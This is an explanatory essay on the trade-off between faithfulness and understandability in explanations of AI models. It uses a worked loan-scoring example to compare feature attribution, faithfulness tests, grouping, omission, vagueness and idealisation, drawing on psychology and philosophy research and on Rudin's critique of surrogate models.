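# The trade-off between faithfulness and understandability in explanations of AI models

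## What faithful, coarse and vague explanations are

Many AI models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. A neural network that sorts brain scans passes each image through millions of arithmetic steps before it produces a label, and even its builders cannot tell from those steps why it produced that label. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to supply such reasons. Its explanations are usually short accounts of what in the input led the model to its output.

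Researchers describe a trade-off between an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, and its understandability, meaning how much of what it conveys the reader takes in correctly. Many readers will not fully take in an explanation that reports in fine detail what drove a decision. A rougher explanation is easier to grasp, but it omits or blurs some of what drove the decision. It is not obvious which to favour, because people may learn less about the model from a precise explanation that nobody absorbs than from a rough one, but the rough one may leave them confidently wrong.

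A good deal of the disagreement turns on what "rougher" means, because people use the word for quite different things. A small made-up case helps to keep them apart. A lender's model scores loan applications, an average applicant scores zero, and the lender refuses anyone below that. One applicant scores −0.12. The model does nothing cleverer than add up eight contributions:

| Feature | Contribution | Group |
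|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | Means |
| Savings | +0.10 | Means |
| Job tenure | +0.04 | Means |
| Debt | −0.25 | Credit record |
| Late payments | −0.20 | Credit record |
| Recent applications | −0.10 | Credit record |
| Account age | +0.05 | Credit record |
| Postcode | −0.06 | Postcode |
| **Total** | **−0.12** | |

### Feature attribution

The middle column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The parts can be table columns, as here, or image pixels, words in a text, or time points in a signal. Baer, Zhang and colleagues count attributions among the most common explanations that people produce for models after training (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026).

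For a plain sum, anyone with access to the model can copy the contributions out. A neural network has no such list inside it, so a method has to work one out, and the usual recipe is to take a feature away, run the model again and record the change. Take income away from the loan application and the score falls from −0.12 to −0.42, so income contributed +0.30. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this one idea underneath 26 methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. On their account three choices separate the methods: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to record (its prediction, say, or its error), and how to boil many recorded changes down to one number per feature. (Another family of methods skips removal and uses gradients, which measure how fast the output moves as one nudges each input very slightly.)

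Removing a feature usually means replacing its value, because most models cannot process an application with a value missing. The replacement might be zero, an average, another applicant's value or, in an image, a blurred patch. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every additive attribution of this kind compares the input with a reference point, whether or not its makers mention one. Income's +0.30 comes from a comparison with an average applicant. The same salary would get a larger number if the comparison were with someone who earns nothing. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who sees only "+0.30" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

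A second complication comes from features that act together. Suppose the lender's model instead subtracted 0.45 only from applicants who had *both* high debt and late payments. Removing either one would restore the whole 0.45, so removing them one at a time would assign −0.45 to each, for a total of twice the real effect. SHAP deals with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all possible combinations of the other features. It would assign −0.225 to each. These scores add up to the real effect, but the even split is a convention, and nothing in the model gives debt an effect of −0.225 on its own. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list scoring each feature separately does not fit a model in which a group of features has to act together.

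People rarely see the raw numbers. For an image, software overlays them on the picture as a heatmap, often called a "saliency map". For a table, it draws a bar chart, with bars to the left and right of zero. For text, it highlights words, though the units vary. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between highlights on single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of whole phrases. Pixel-by-pixel image maps tend to be speckled with noise, and Sarpong and Commey note that a map usually needs smoothing, or pooling into regions, before a human can read it. So the explanation people see is often already coarser than the raw numbers.

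### Faithfulness, and why nobody measures it directly

Faithfulness (called "correctness" or "fidelity" in some papers) is how well an explanation matches the model, regardless of whether the model is any good. If postcode moved the applicant's score by −0.06, an explanation that shows −0.06 for postcode is faithful, even if no lender should use postcodes.

One can check whether an explanation of the loan model is faithful by looking at the model. Nobody can see what drove a large network's output, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. Two common ones are deletion tests and overlap with a known true region, but Baer and colleagues write of these that "Neither measures it directly."

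A deletion test checks an explanation's ranking of features by removing them in order, starting with the top-ranked. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, explains that if the top-ranked features really drive the prediction, removing them first should change the output more, and sooner, than removing features in any other order. The applicant was refused mainly because of debt. Setting debt to its average value raises the score from −0.12 to +0.13, which turns the refusal into an approval. If a bad explanation ranked postcode first, setting postcode to its average would only raise the score to −0.06. Researchers plot the output against the number of features removed and take the area under the curve as the result. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines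 the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Researchers can use a simpler pair of tests for text. The first deletes the highlighted words to see whether the model's confidence drops, and the second keeps only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, require more than a correct ranking of features. They remove many random sets of features and correlate each set's summed attributions with the resulting change in output. The loan table would get a perfect correlation. For instance, the attributions for debt and late payments sum to −0.45, and removing both features raises the model's score by exactly 0.45.

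These tests also work on larger units. *GNN-VIEW* runs its deletions twice, once on single entries and once on whole fields (one weather variable at one time step over the entire map). A loan explanation that gave the whole credit record one number, −0.50, would also pass, because removing all four credit-record features changes the score by 0.50.

Deleting a feature can create an input unlike any the model was trained on. If the applicant's income is set to zero but the savings and long job tenure are left in place, the model's output may change because the combination is unfamiliar, and the test will attribute the change to income. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes attempts to fix this. One method, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the features already removed, which makes such inputs familiar but means the test evaluates a different model.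 Another, ROAD, fills the gap with estimated values, because its developers found that the shape of the deleted patch alone can reveal what the picture showed.

The choice of filler can change which attribution methods score best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. When they changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, the ranking of the methods changed. They also proved that this happens with a linear model, which is about as simple as the lender's. If zeros replace the deleted features, the output loses each feature's weight multiplied by its value, so methods that rank features by that product score best. If random noise replaces them, the expected change in the output depends on the weight alone, so methods that report only weights score best. None of the usual fillers both removed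 the information and left a natural-looking image.

Overlap tests leave the input unchanged. Someone marks the region where the evidence ought to be, such as the tumour in a scan, and the test checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside it (the "pointing game") or what share of the map's total score does. This measures agreement with the person who marked the region. In the lender's case, a credit officer might mark debt and late payments as the proper grounds for refusal. An attribution that pointed to those two would then score well even if the model had relied entirely on postcode. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes two such errors for images. When a model relies on background that happens to occur with the target, a map that highlights the target scores well despite being unfaithful, and a faithful map, which highlights the background, scores poorly.

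Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a tumour classifier on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with and without a technique meant to make its heatmaps more consistent. With the technique, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%. The faithfulness scores were mixed: insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third, region-by-region test stayed at 0.57. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a heatmap that highlights the tumour more could even be less faithful, and the overlap score would not detect this. The experiment used one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed, but that is enough to show that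 better overlap doesn't by itself establish greater faithfulness.

A map that contains no information about the model can also get an overlap score well above zero. *READ* (2026) included a control map that marks the centre of the frame, whatever the video or model, and its score was substantial, presumably because people film things in the middle. Standard corrections for chance agreement exist, but *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that medical imaging papers do not usually apply one.

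Overlap is a much more reliable measure when the experimenters themselves decide which region matters. Baer and colleagues did this by generating their own signals and simulating the classifier too. Generating only the data gives a weaker guarantee, because a model trained on it may reach the right answers in a way the designers did not intend. In all other cases, "more faithful" in a results table means "scored higher on a particular test, with a particular filler or outline".

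### Four ways to make an explanation simpler

Faithfulness can be split into soundness and completeness, terms that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of a music recommender. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which everything in the explanation is true of the model. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation covers everything that drives the model. A designer can lower one without lowering the other. Showing only some of the real reasons makes an explanation less complete. Showing a simpler mechanism than the real one, as happens with a surrogate model (a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one), makes it less sound.

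(Sarpong and Commey, like most of the mathematical literature, use "completeness" for something narrower, namely that the attributions add up to the output minus the reference output. In what follows it has Kulesza's meaning.)

Now the refused applicant can get a simpler explanation in at least four ways.

| What changes | What the applicant reads | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight contributions | Yes | Yes |
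| Coarser units | Means +0.44, credit record −0.50, postcode −0.06 | Yes | Yes, group by group |
| Fewer items | Among other things: income +0.30, debt −0.25, late payments −0.20 | Yes | No |
| A vaguer claim | "Mostly your credit record" | Yes | No |
| A false claim | "Only your debt" | No | No |

Coarser units change an explanation's grain, the size of the things it describes. The three groups still add up to −0.12 and cover every feature, but the applicant loses the detail inside each group, including that account age helped by 0.05. "Credit record −0.50" is consistent with that detail, but the applicant could easily and wrongly conclude from it that every item on the record counted against them.

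Listing fewer items omits information. The three contributions in the table are exact, and the five missing ones add up to only +0.03, so the applicant gets close to the right total (−0.15). This version is sound because it says "among other things"; it would be false if the lender presented the three as the full list. Similarly, "Your debt counted against you" is true but very incomplete. Adding "only" would make it false, since an average record on late payments would by itself have raised the score to +0.08 and got the loan approved.

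A vague explanation makes a claim that fits many ways the model might work. "Mostly your credit record" is a true answer to why the lender refused, because the credit record accounts for 0.50 of the 0.56 by which groups pulled the score down. But it would be equally true if late payments had lowered the score by the whole 0.50 and debt had no effect, so it doesn't help the applicant decide which to fix first. Vague explanations are often coarse too, but they don't have to be. "Credit record −0.50" is coarse but exact, while "late payments hurt you somewhat" is fine-grained but vague.

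So three of the four simplifications (grouping, omission and vagueness) can leave every statement true. An argument against telling people false things about a model therefore doesn't rule them out. Objections to these three have to be about what readers will wrongly infer or be unable to find out.

### Complexity as entropy

Complexity is how much an explanation asks its reader to process. Counting the items is the obvious measure, but it treats eight equal contributions and one giant with seven crumbs as the same load. Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead, a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is. Drop the plus and minus signs, divide each contribution by the total to get its share *p*, and compute

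H = −Σ p log₂ p

The eight loan contributions have absolute sizes that add up to 1.10, so income has a share of 27% and job tenure less than 4%. The entropy comes to about 2.68 bits. For comparison, eight equal shares would give 3 bits, and a single feature with everything would give 0. The three groups have shares of 44%, 50% and 6%, and an entropy of about 1.26 bits. Put another way, the full list is about as spread out as 6.4 equally important features would be, and the grouped one as 2.4. (Bhatt and colleagues take natural logarithms, which makes the same two figures 1.86 and 0.88.)

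A computer can calculate entropy without asking anyone, but Subhash and colleagues caution that it may not match how people think of complexity. The version with only income, debt and late payments has three items, like the grouped version, but its entropy is higher, at 1.57 bits, because its shares are more even. People are very unlikely to find it harder to read for that reason. The explanation "only your debt" has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, yet it is the only false explanation in the table. A method that minimizes entropy therefore needs a separate check on truth.

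### What the reader gets out of it

Faithfulness and complexity are properties of an explanation, but understandability also depends on the reader, so an explanation can score well on the first two and still be hard to understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives its own loan example, in which the lender attributes a refusal to the applicant's low "income" and low "character". Most people know what income is, but it is unclear what "character" means in a model, and swapping one word for the other does not change the entropy. Understandability also varies by reader, since a loan officer can probably take in all eight rows of the table at a glance and a first-time applicant may not.

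Plausibility and usefulness are easy to mistake for understandability. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender left postcode off the list without saying so, many applicants would find the list more convincing, because they expect a lender to look at debts and late payments. They would also lose the one item that might have led them to complain. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what its reader can do, so it depends on the reader's task. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who will act on the list and so needs it to be short and free of features that make no difference, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who would rather weed out some false leads than miss a real one. The lender's three groups would be enough for an auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood,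 because postcode has its own line, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether to pay off debt or stop applying for cards.

Researchers often test understanding with a task, because asking people whether they understood mostly reveals how they feel about the explanation. In the standard task, forward simulation, people study a model's explanations and then predict its output on new inputs. The share they get right measures their understanding. For example, a second applicant might be identical to the first except for an average record on late payments. A reader of the full table can add 0.20 to −0.12 and correctly predict approval. A reader of the grouped version knows that the credit record improved but not by how much, and has to guess. A reader who believed "only your debt" will wrongly predict another refusal. If a third applicant's whole credit record is average, a reader of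 the grouped version gets the answer, +0.38, in one step, while a reader of the full table must pick out the right four rows and add them correctly.

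## The case for coarser explanations

The most faithful explanation of a neural network's output is a full record of the computation, including every parameter (the numbers the network learned in training) and every step of arithmetic. But such a record is too long for anyone to use. ResNet-50, a popular image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, and a person reading one per second without stopping would need nearly ten months to read them all.

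Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, build a general argument on this. All the parameters together would in principle let a user predict the classifier's output on any image, but no user could take them in. A drastically simplified account is easy to take in, but it may be wrong about the rule the classifier uses, and then the user will predict badly too. They conclude that the most useful explanations "should lie somewhere in the middle of this trade-off". Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

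1. The most faithful explanation is the model's full computation, which nobody can use.
2. Readers have limited attention and memory, so they take in only part of a long explanation.
3. Beyond some point, added detail therefore costs more understanding than it brings.
4. So the most useful explanation is less detailed than the most faithful one.

The claim that added detail eventually reduces understanding needs more support than it gets here, because limited attention doesn't by itself make extra detail harmful. Suppose the refused loan applicant can remember three contributions. If the lender lists all eight with the largest first, the applicant can read income, debt and late payments, then stop, and know as much as someone who got a list of three. The other five rows do harm only if they interfere, for instance if the applicant remembers the wrong three rows, mixes up the numbers, or sees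 the table and gives up. Interference seems likely with a heatmap of 50,000 pixels, which has no obvious place to start, and much less likely with a short, sorted bar chart.

### People expect a selection of causes

Everyday explanations leave out most causes. After a house fire, an investigator mentions the faulty wiring and not the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this observation into explainable AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology. Miller argues that people select one or two causes of an event rather than expecting all of them, and that they usually have a contrast in mind, such as why the lender refused *rather than approved*. Few applicants who ask a lender to explain a decision are asking for all eight contributions.

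American credit law similarly allows a lender to leave out minor reasons when it explains a refusal. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes the rule that a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for its decision. The same rule requires the lender to describe accurately the factors it actually considered.

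People may not want explanations as short as Miller's account suggests. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), including Miller, tested this in *Explainable agency* with a program that draws logical conclusions about, for example, whether a ship is fishing illegally. They wrote three rules for shortening the program's explanations, each of which removed one type of information that had played a part in its reasoning, and showed the results to 123 online workers and five industry experts. People generally preferred the more complex versions, but they did want low-level steps of logic removed, and they gave lower ratings to explanations padded with common sense or unnecessary background. They seem to have wanted to know the causes without following every step of the logic.

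Earlier studies that Blom and colleagues review are just as mixed. Lombrozo found that people favoured simpler explanations of invented alien diseases, but chose a more complex one if they learned that it was more probable. Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from websites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" and found that people gave higher ratings to those with more causal mechanisms. These studies concern which explanations people like, so they bear on plausibility more than on understanding, because someone can be very satisfied with an explanation and learn little from it.

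### Gist and verbatim detail

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologist Valerie Reyna helped to develop, gives a reason to expect coarse explanations to work better, as well as please people more. According to the theory, people store information both verbatim, with its exact details (a 6% chance of rain), and as gist, its simple meaning ("essentially no chance of rain"). They store gists at several levels of precision, from "some or none" through "more or less" to nearly the exact figure, and they prefer to decide with the least precise one that still distinguishes their options. Someone choosing between the beach and the cinema, for example, doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 6% or 7%.

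A gist in this sense interprets a number rather than just rounding it. Broniatowski describes two programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, where half the accounts are of each kind. One is right 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. A novice will think the first is better, but an expert sees that it does about as well as tossing a coin, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if its answers were swapped. The expert's gist ("no accuracy" against "some accuracy") is less precise than the numbers but more useful. Research on the theory has also found that experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field, so people don't prefer gist only because they lack knowledge.

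If the theory is right, readers of a detailed explanation will form a gist of it anyway. An applicant who studies all eight rows of the loan table will probably conclude something like "my debts sank me". The lender can either leave applicants to form their own gist or write one for them, which it can at least check against the model. More accurate details wouldn't necessarily produce a better gist, because according to the theory, people form gists alongside their memory of the details, not from it.

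A weakness of this support is that the gists in Broniatowski's report often explain what an output means rather than what produced it. In one example, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The detailed account lists the model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms. The gist is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and can harm other people if doctors prescribe them needlessly. That is probably what a doctor needs to decide, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at 5–10%. A doctor who read only the gist could not notice if the model had, say, ignored a fever.

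Broniatowski uses "explanation" for an account of a model's mechanism, which suits developers, and "interpretation" for the meaning of an output, which suits most other people. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure the two separately because researchers often conflate them. So fuzzy-trace theory gives good reason to think that people decide by gist, but only indirect support for the idea that a gist will teach them how a model works.

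### When people accept a compressed claim

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, come closer to testing how much causal detail people want. They ran six experiments with 2,364 participants. In the first, each of 450 people read a report on an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In the report on the insect, the Bricofly, 70% of larvae developed blue wings in a warm, dry tank, and only 1% did in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the version of the report. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. For the Bricofly, the main comparison was between "a warm tank causes blue wings" and "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings".

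If the figure for warm, humid tanks is also 70%, humidity makes no difference and the shorter claim loses nothing. If the figure is 98%, the shorter claim hides something. Kinney and Lombrozo measure the loss in bits:

L = CMI(C, E) − CMI(Ĉ, E)

E is the effect (blue wings), C is the detailed set of causes (warmth and humidity), and Ĉ is the compressed set (warmth alone). CMI, or causal mutual information, is how much one learns about the effect, on average, from knowing how an experimenter set the causes. The losses for the three versions of the report were 0, 0.01 and 0.06 bits. In a second experiment, 483 people rated the shorter claim before being asked about the longer ones. The baseline was 55% instead of 70%, which made the losses larger.

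| Experiment | Information lost (bits) | People who rated the shorter claim above the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 36% |
| First | 0.01 | 21% |
| First | 0.06 | 10% |
| Second | 0 | 39% |
| Second | 0.04 | 10% |
| Second | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people in both experiments rated the shorter claim higher when it lost no information. The ratings did not differ significantly at a loss of 0.01 bits, and people rated the longer claim higher at losses of 0.04 bits or more. It made no significant difference whether the shorter claim merged two categories or dropped a background condition. In the loan example, these simplifications correspond to grouping features and listing fewer of them, so people seem to judge both by how much information they lose. A third experiment ruled out the rival theory that people prefer whichever cause makes the biggest difference to the chance of the effect.

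People also cared whether the lost information would have changed a decision. In the fourth experiment, 372 people chose either headache medicines for a pharmacy or training programmes for new employees. In the pharmacy task, one type of an invented ingredient, Reptol, helped 85% or 98% of patients, and the other type helped 70%. When participants were told to stock anything that helped at least half of patients, both types qualified, and participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the claim that specified the better type, however much information the short claim lost. When they were told to stock only medicines that helped at least 80%, only the better type qualified, and they clearly preferred the more specific claim. About half of the recruits failed the comprehension checks, but the results were similar with them included. In the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote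 their own summaries, and they more often lumped the two types together explicitly when the difference didn't affect their decision.

This idea can be formalized as the value of lost information. It measures how much worse off a person would be, on average, choosing with the compressed account instead of the detailed one. By this measure, the lender's three groups leave the auditor no worse off but may leave the applicant much worse off.

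In the sixth experiment, 202 people played a game in which they could buy a card with notes on the strength of five remedies. The short card listed mushrooms as stronger than flowers, and the long one ranked all five remedies. When both cost 100 coins, a large majority bought the long card. When the long card cost 120, many switched to the short one, and more did so if the mushrooms were all about equally strong (80, 81 and 82 points) than if they differed a lot (63, 81 and 99). A second version of the experiment replicated the effect of price but not the effect of how much information the short card left out.

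These experiments support the idea that people trade detail against brevity fairly sensibly, but they give weaker support to the idea that detail hinders them. Even when the extra detail was useless, only 36–39% of people rated the shorter claim strictly higher, and when detail was free, most people chose it. Two causes or five remedies may not have been enough detail to hinder anyone. Participants could also see the full data when they rated the claims, whereas a reader of an AI explanation usually has nothing to check it against.

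Another difference is that these experiments tested general claims of the form "warm tanks cause blue wings", whereas a feature attribution explains a particular event, such as the refusal of one applicant. Kinney and Lombrozo note that when Bechlivanidis and colleagues had people judge explanations of particular events, people preferred concrete detail to abstraction, even detail that didn't help to predict the outcome. Kinney and Lombrozo think the two results needn't conflict, because explaining a particular event is a different task from finding a general pattern. The Bricofly experiments are closer to the case of a user who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general.

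### Does vague wording help?

The shorter claims in the Bricofly experiments were less detailed but still fairly definite. "Mostly your credit record" is vaguer, and defending it would require showing that vagueness helps readers. Economists and linguists have looked for such a benefit for decades, because people speak vaguely all the time and it is hard to explain why.

In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Lipman (2025) asks why people use "tall" with no fixed meaning when they could agree that it means, say, above 6 foot 2. Lipman calls a word vague if it doesn't pick out a definite set of things. "Above six feet" gives less information than "6 foot 2", but it isn't vague in this sense, because it is clear who is above six feet. This sense is narrower than the one in which an explanation is vague if it fits many ways the model might work. If "mostly" means "more than half", then "mostly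 your credit record" has a sharp boundary and Lipman would count it as precise, even though it leaves open whether the problem was debt or late payments.

Lipman analyses a simple game in which a speaker observes something, such as a person's height, and sends one of a limited number of words to a hearer, who then acts. Both get the same payoff, so the speaker has no reason to hide anything. Lipman represents vagueness as randomness, so for a borderline height the speaker sometimes says "tall" and sometimes doesn't. He proves that such a language can never beat the best precise one. Choosing randomly among precise rules gives the players an average of those rules' payoffs, which can't be higher than the payoff from the best rule. They could therefore do at least as well by always using that rule.

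In one of his examples, a hearer has to pick out Mr X at the airport from a speaker's description of his height. The hearer can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone, and has one guess. If the speaker has only two words, the best language uses one for heights below the median and the other for heights above it, and the hearer approaches the shortest person on hearing the first and the tallest on hearing the second. With two other people at the airport and all heights equally likely, this works 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess. Knowing Mr X's exact height would raise the rate only to 63%, and three words would achieve the same rate because the hearer has only three people to choose from. Coarse language therefore loses nothing of value in this case, but the words that achieve this all have sharp boundaries.

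Lipman considers the obvious defences of vagueness and finds that the standard model has an answer to each. If people can't see heights exactly, they can draw the line at what they estimate. If "tall" means something different for babies and basketball players, each context can have its own line. If all those lines are hard to remember, someone has to show that vague meanings are easier to remember. He doesn't conclude that people have been speaking badly for thousands of years. He thinks the model is missing something about the limits of human minds, though he doesn't know what. (The paper's abstract consists of the words "I don't know.")

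Other researchers have found uses for vagueness by defining it differently. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) argue that a vague word can carry strictly more information than a precise one, and that this is compatible with Lipman's result. For example, "around 40" suggests that 40 is the likeliest value and that others get less likely with distance, while "between 30 and 50" treats every value in the range alike. Many feature attribution methods estimate attributions from random samples, and "around −0.25" may describe such an estimate better than a range would. In *Vague language and context dependence*, Lim and Wu count a word as vague if its meaning shifts with the context, and they found in laboratory experiments that people can communicate effectively with such words. This shows that vague language can work, but not that its vagueness makes it work better.

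Matt Green and Kees van Deemter tested the benefits of vague wording on readers. In *Vagueness as Cost Reduction*, they had people follow instructions that identified something by its quantity, in either vague or exact wording. Such comparisons are difficult because vague wording usually changes several things at once. "The one with many" has borderline cases, but it also avoids using a number and can be easier to check at a glance. "The one with more" has the same two advantages without borderline cases. So they ran a series of experiments to try to separate the effect of borderline cases from the effects of the other features that tend to come with them. *The utility of vagueness* (2013) reports the fourth experiment.

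In *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, Green and van Deemter (2019) review earlier experiments as well as their own. They argue that vague expressions can help readers, but that all the benefits come from features of the wording other than its vagueness.

A designer can leave the numbers out of an explanation and still make a definite claim that somebody could check against the model, such as "your credit record lowered your score more than anything else did". Many applicants would probably also find "your credit record was rather poor" easier to read than "credit record −0.50", but that wording is less definite.

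### Falsehoods that help people understand

The arguments so far support explanations that are less detailed but still true. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that an account can give *better* understanding because some of its details are false. The standard example is the ideal gas, an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no space and never attract each other. This model explains why halving the volume of a real gas doubles its pressure, since the size and attraction of the molecules hardly matter at ordinary pressures. Including them would make the model more accurate but the relationship between volume and pressure harder to see.

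Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017), and argues that they are part of scientists' understanding rather than temporary stand-ins for the truth. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that they are everywhere in science because the world is complex, human minds are limited, and each researcher wants to bring out a particular causal pattern. Will Fleisher applies the idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). A surrogate model misdescribes the network it imitates, much as the ideal gas model misdescribes real gases, but Fleisher argues that this alone doesn't stop it from helping people understand the network.

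How well the comparison holds depends on what the reader knows. Take the variant of the lender's model that subtracts 0.45 only from applicants who have both high debt and late payments. An explanation that assigns −0.225 to each is a kind of idealisation, because it treats the two as separate causes. It gets the total right and correctly shows that both mattered. But an applicant who trusts it will expect to gain 0.225 by clearing the debt and another 0.225 by fixing the late payments, when in fact fixing either one gains the full 0.45 and fixing the other adds nothing. Physics students learn at what pressures the ideal gas law stops working, but loan applicants aren't taught where their explanation fails, so they can't tell which of its implications to ignore.

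Philosophy of science also offers arguments against vague explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on several philosophical traditions to list the virtues of a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. They favour brevity because they think compression and comprehension are closely linked. But they also want explanations that rule a lot out and are "hard to vary", a term from the physicist David Deutsch. Roughly, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its fit to the data by more than it adds in complexity.

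"Credit record −0.50" does well by these standards because anyone can check it by running the model on the same applicant with an average credit record. "Mostly your credit record" does badly because, if the applicant pays off the debt and the score doesn't move, the lender can still defend the statement by attributing the score to the late payments.

### How much coarser, and in what way

The trade-off argument establishes that some explanation between "all 25 million parameters" and "nothing" is more useful than either. This is hardly in doubt, but it settles very little about the explanations people actually get. A heatmap for a typical ResNet-50 input of 224 by 224 pixels is already an extremely compressed account of the network, with about 50,000 scores, a five-hundredth of the number of parameters. The argument doesn't establish whether people would learn more from a heatmap with ten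 regions or from one with extra information about how the pixels interact.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liedeker and colleagues that found a "sweet spot" of complexity. Too much detail overwhelmed people, and too little seemed unhelpful or misleading to them. But the right level may differ for other users and tasks. Broniatowski reports that people who are good with numbers, or who enjoy mental effort, rely more on precise information, and the pharmacy experiment shows that the same person can need more or less detail depending on the decision.

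Explanations also vary in both length and accuracy, though "somewhere in the middle" suggests a single scale. Readers can't absorb the full computation, while the oversimplified account that worries Colin and colleagues is wrong about the model. An explanation can get much shorter without becoming less true, as the three groups in the loan example show, so a designer need not start with false claims to spare readers' attention. Kinney and Lombrozo's experiments on compressed claims, in which they treat all the serious candidates as true, directly support grouping and omission. Vagueness has much less support, and false claims have only the argument from idealisation, which works best for readers who know where the idealisation breaks down.

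Even leaving a detail out of an explanation can give readers an unintended impression. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many families increases bicycle purchases with the claim that living in an *affluent* neighbourhood with many families does. The two claims describe the data differently, and they can also signal how much the speaker cares about affluence. Similarly, a lender who leaves postcode off a list of reasons may give the impression that postcode plays no part, or that nobody needs to care if it does. Adding "among other things" keeps the list true, but readers may well pay little attention to the phrase.

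Some designers go further than the trade-off argument can justify. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, and used the answers to instruct a language model to explain a fake-review detector in terms its users would recognise. In ratings by 166 people, these explanations had advantages over highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction and trust. One complaint about highlighting is that it tends to pick out statistical correlations the detector has learned rather than cues that people consider meaningful. But those correlations are the most important thing to learn for someone who wants to know what the detector relies on, and an explanation built around the user's own ideas could easily leave them out.

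## The case for putting faithfulness first

Someone who receives a wrong explanation of a model usually cannot tell which part is wrong. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, builds on this to argue against using complicated models with explanations attached for decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment. By an explanation, Rudin mostly means a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original. If the surrogate matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so every surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false account of their case. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

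A lender could catch some of these errors by running both models on each applicant and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. This check would miss cases where the two models agree for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same result. A surrogate can therefore predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what caused them. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

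Rudin also objects to explanations that are true but leave out too much. In one example, a heatmap of the evidence that a photo shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it shows a flute. The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, which stand in for a whole model. An explanation that groups features or lists fewer of them can still contain only true statements, so only Rudin's complaint about omission applies to it. Rudin recommends using models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. One such model, with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, predicted arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

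### How the postcode disappears

Leaving out even a small effect can matter a lot. The lender's short list includes only the three largest contributions (income, debt and late payments). Postcode, at −0.06, ranks sixth out of eight by size, so even a list of five would omit it, as does "Mostly your credit record". But postcodes often correlate with wealth and ethnicity, so postcode may be the item a regulator most needs to see.

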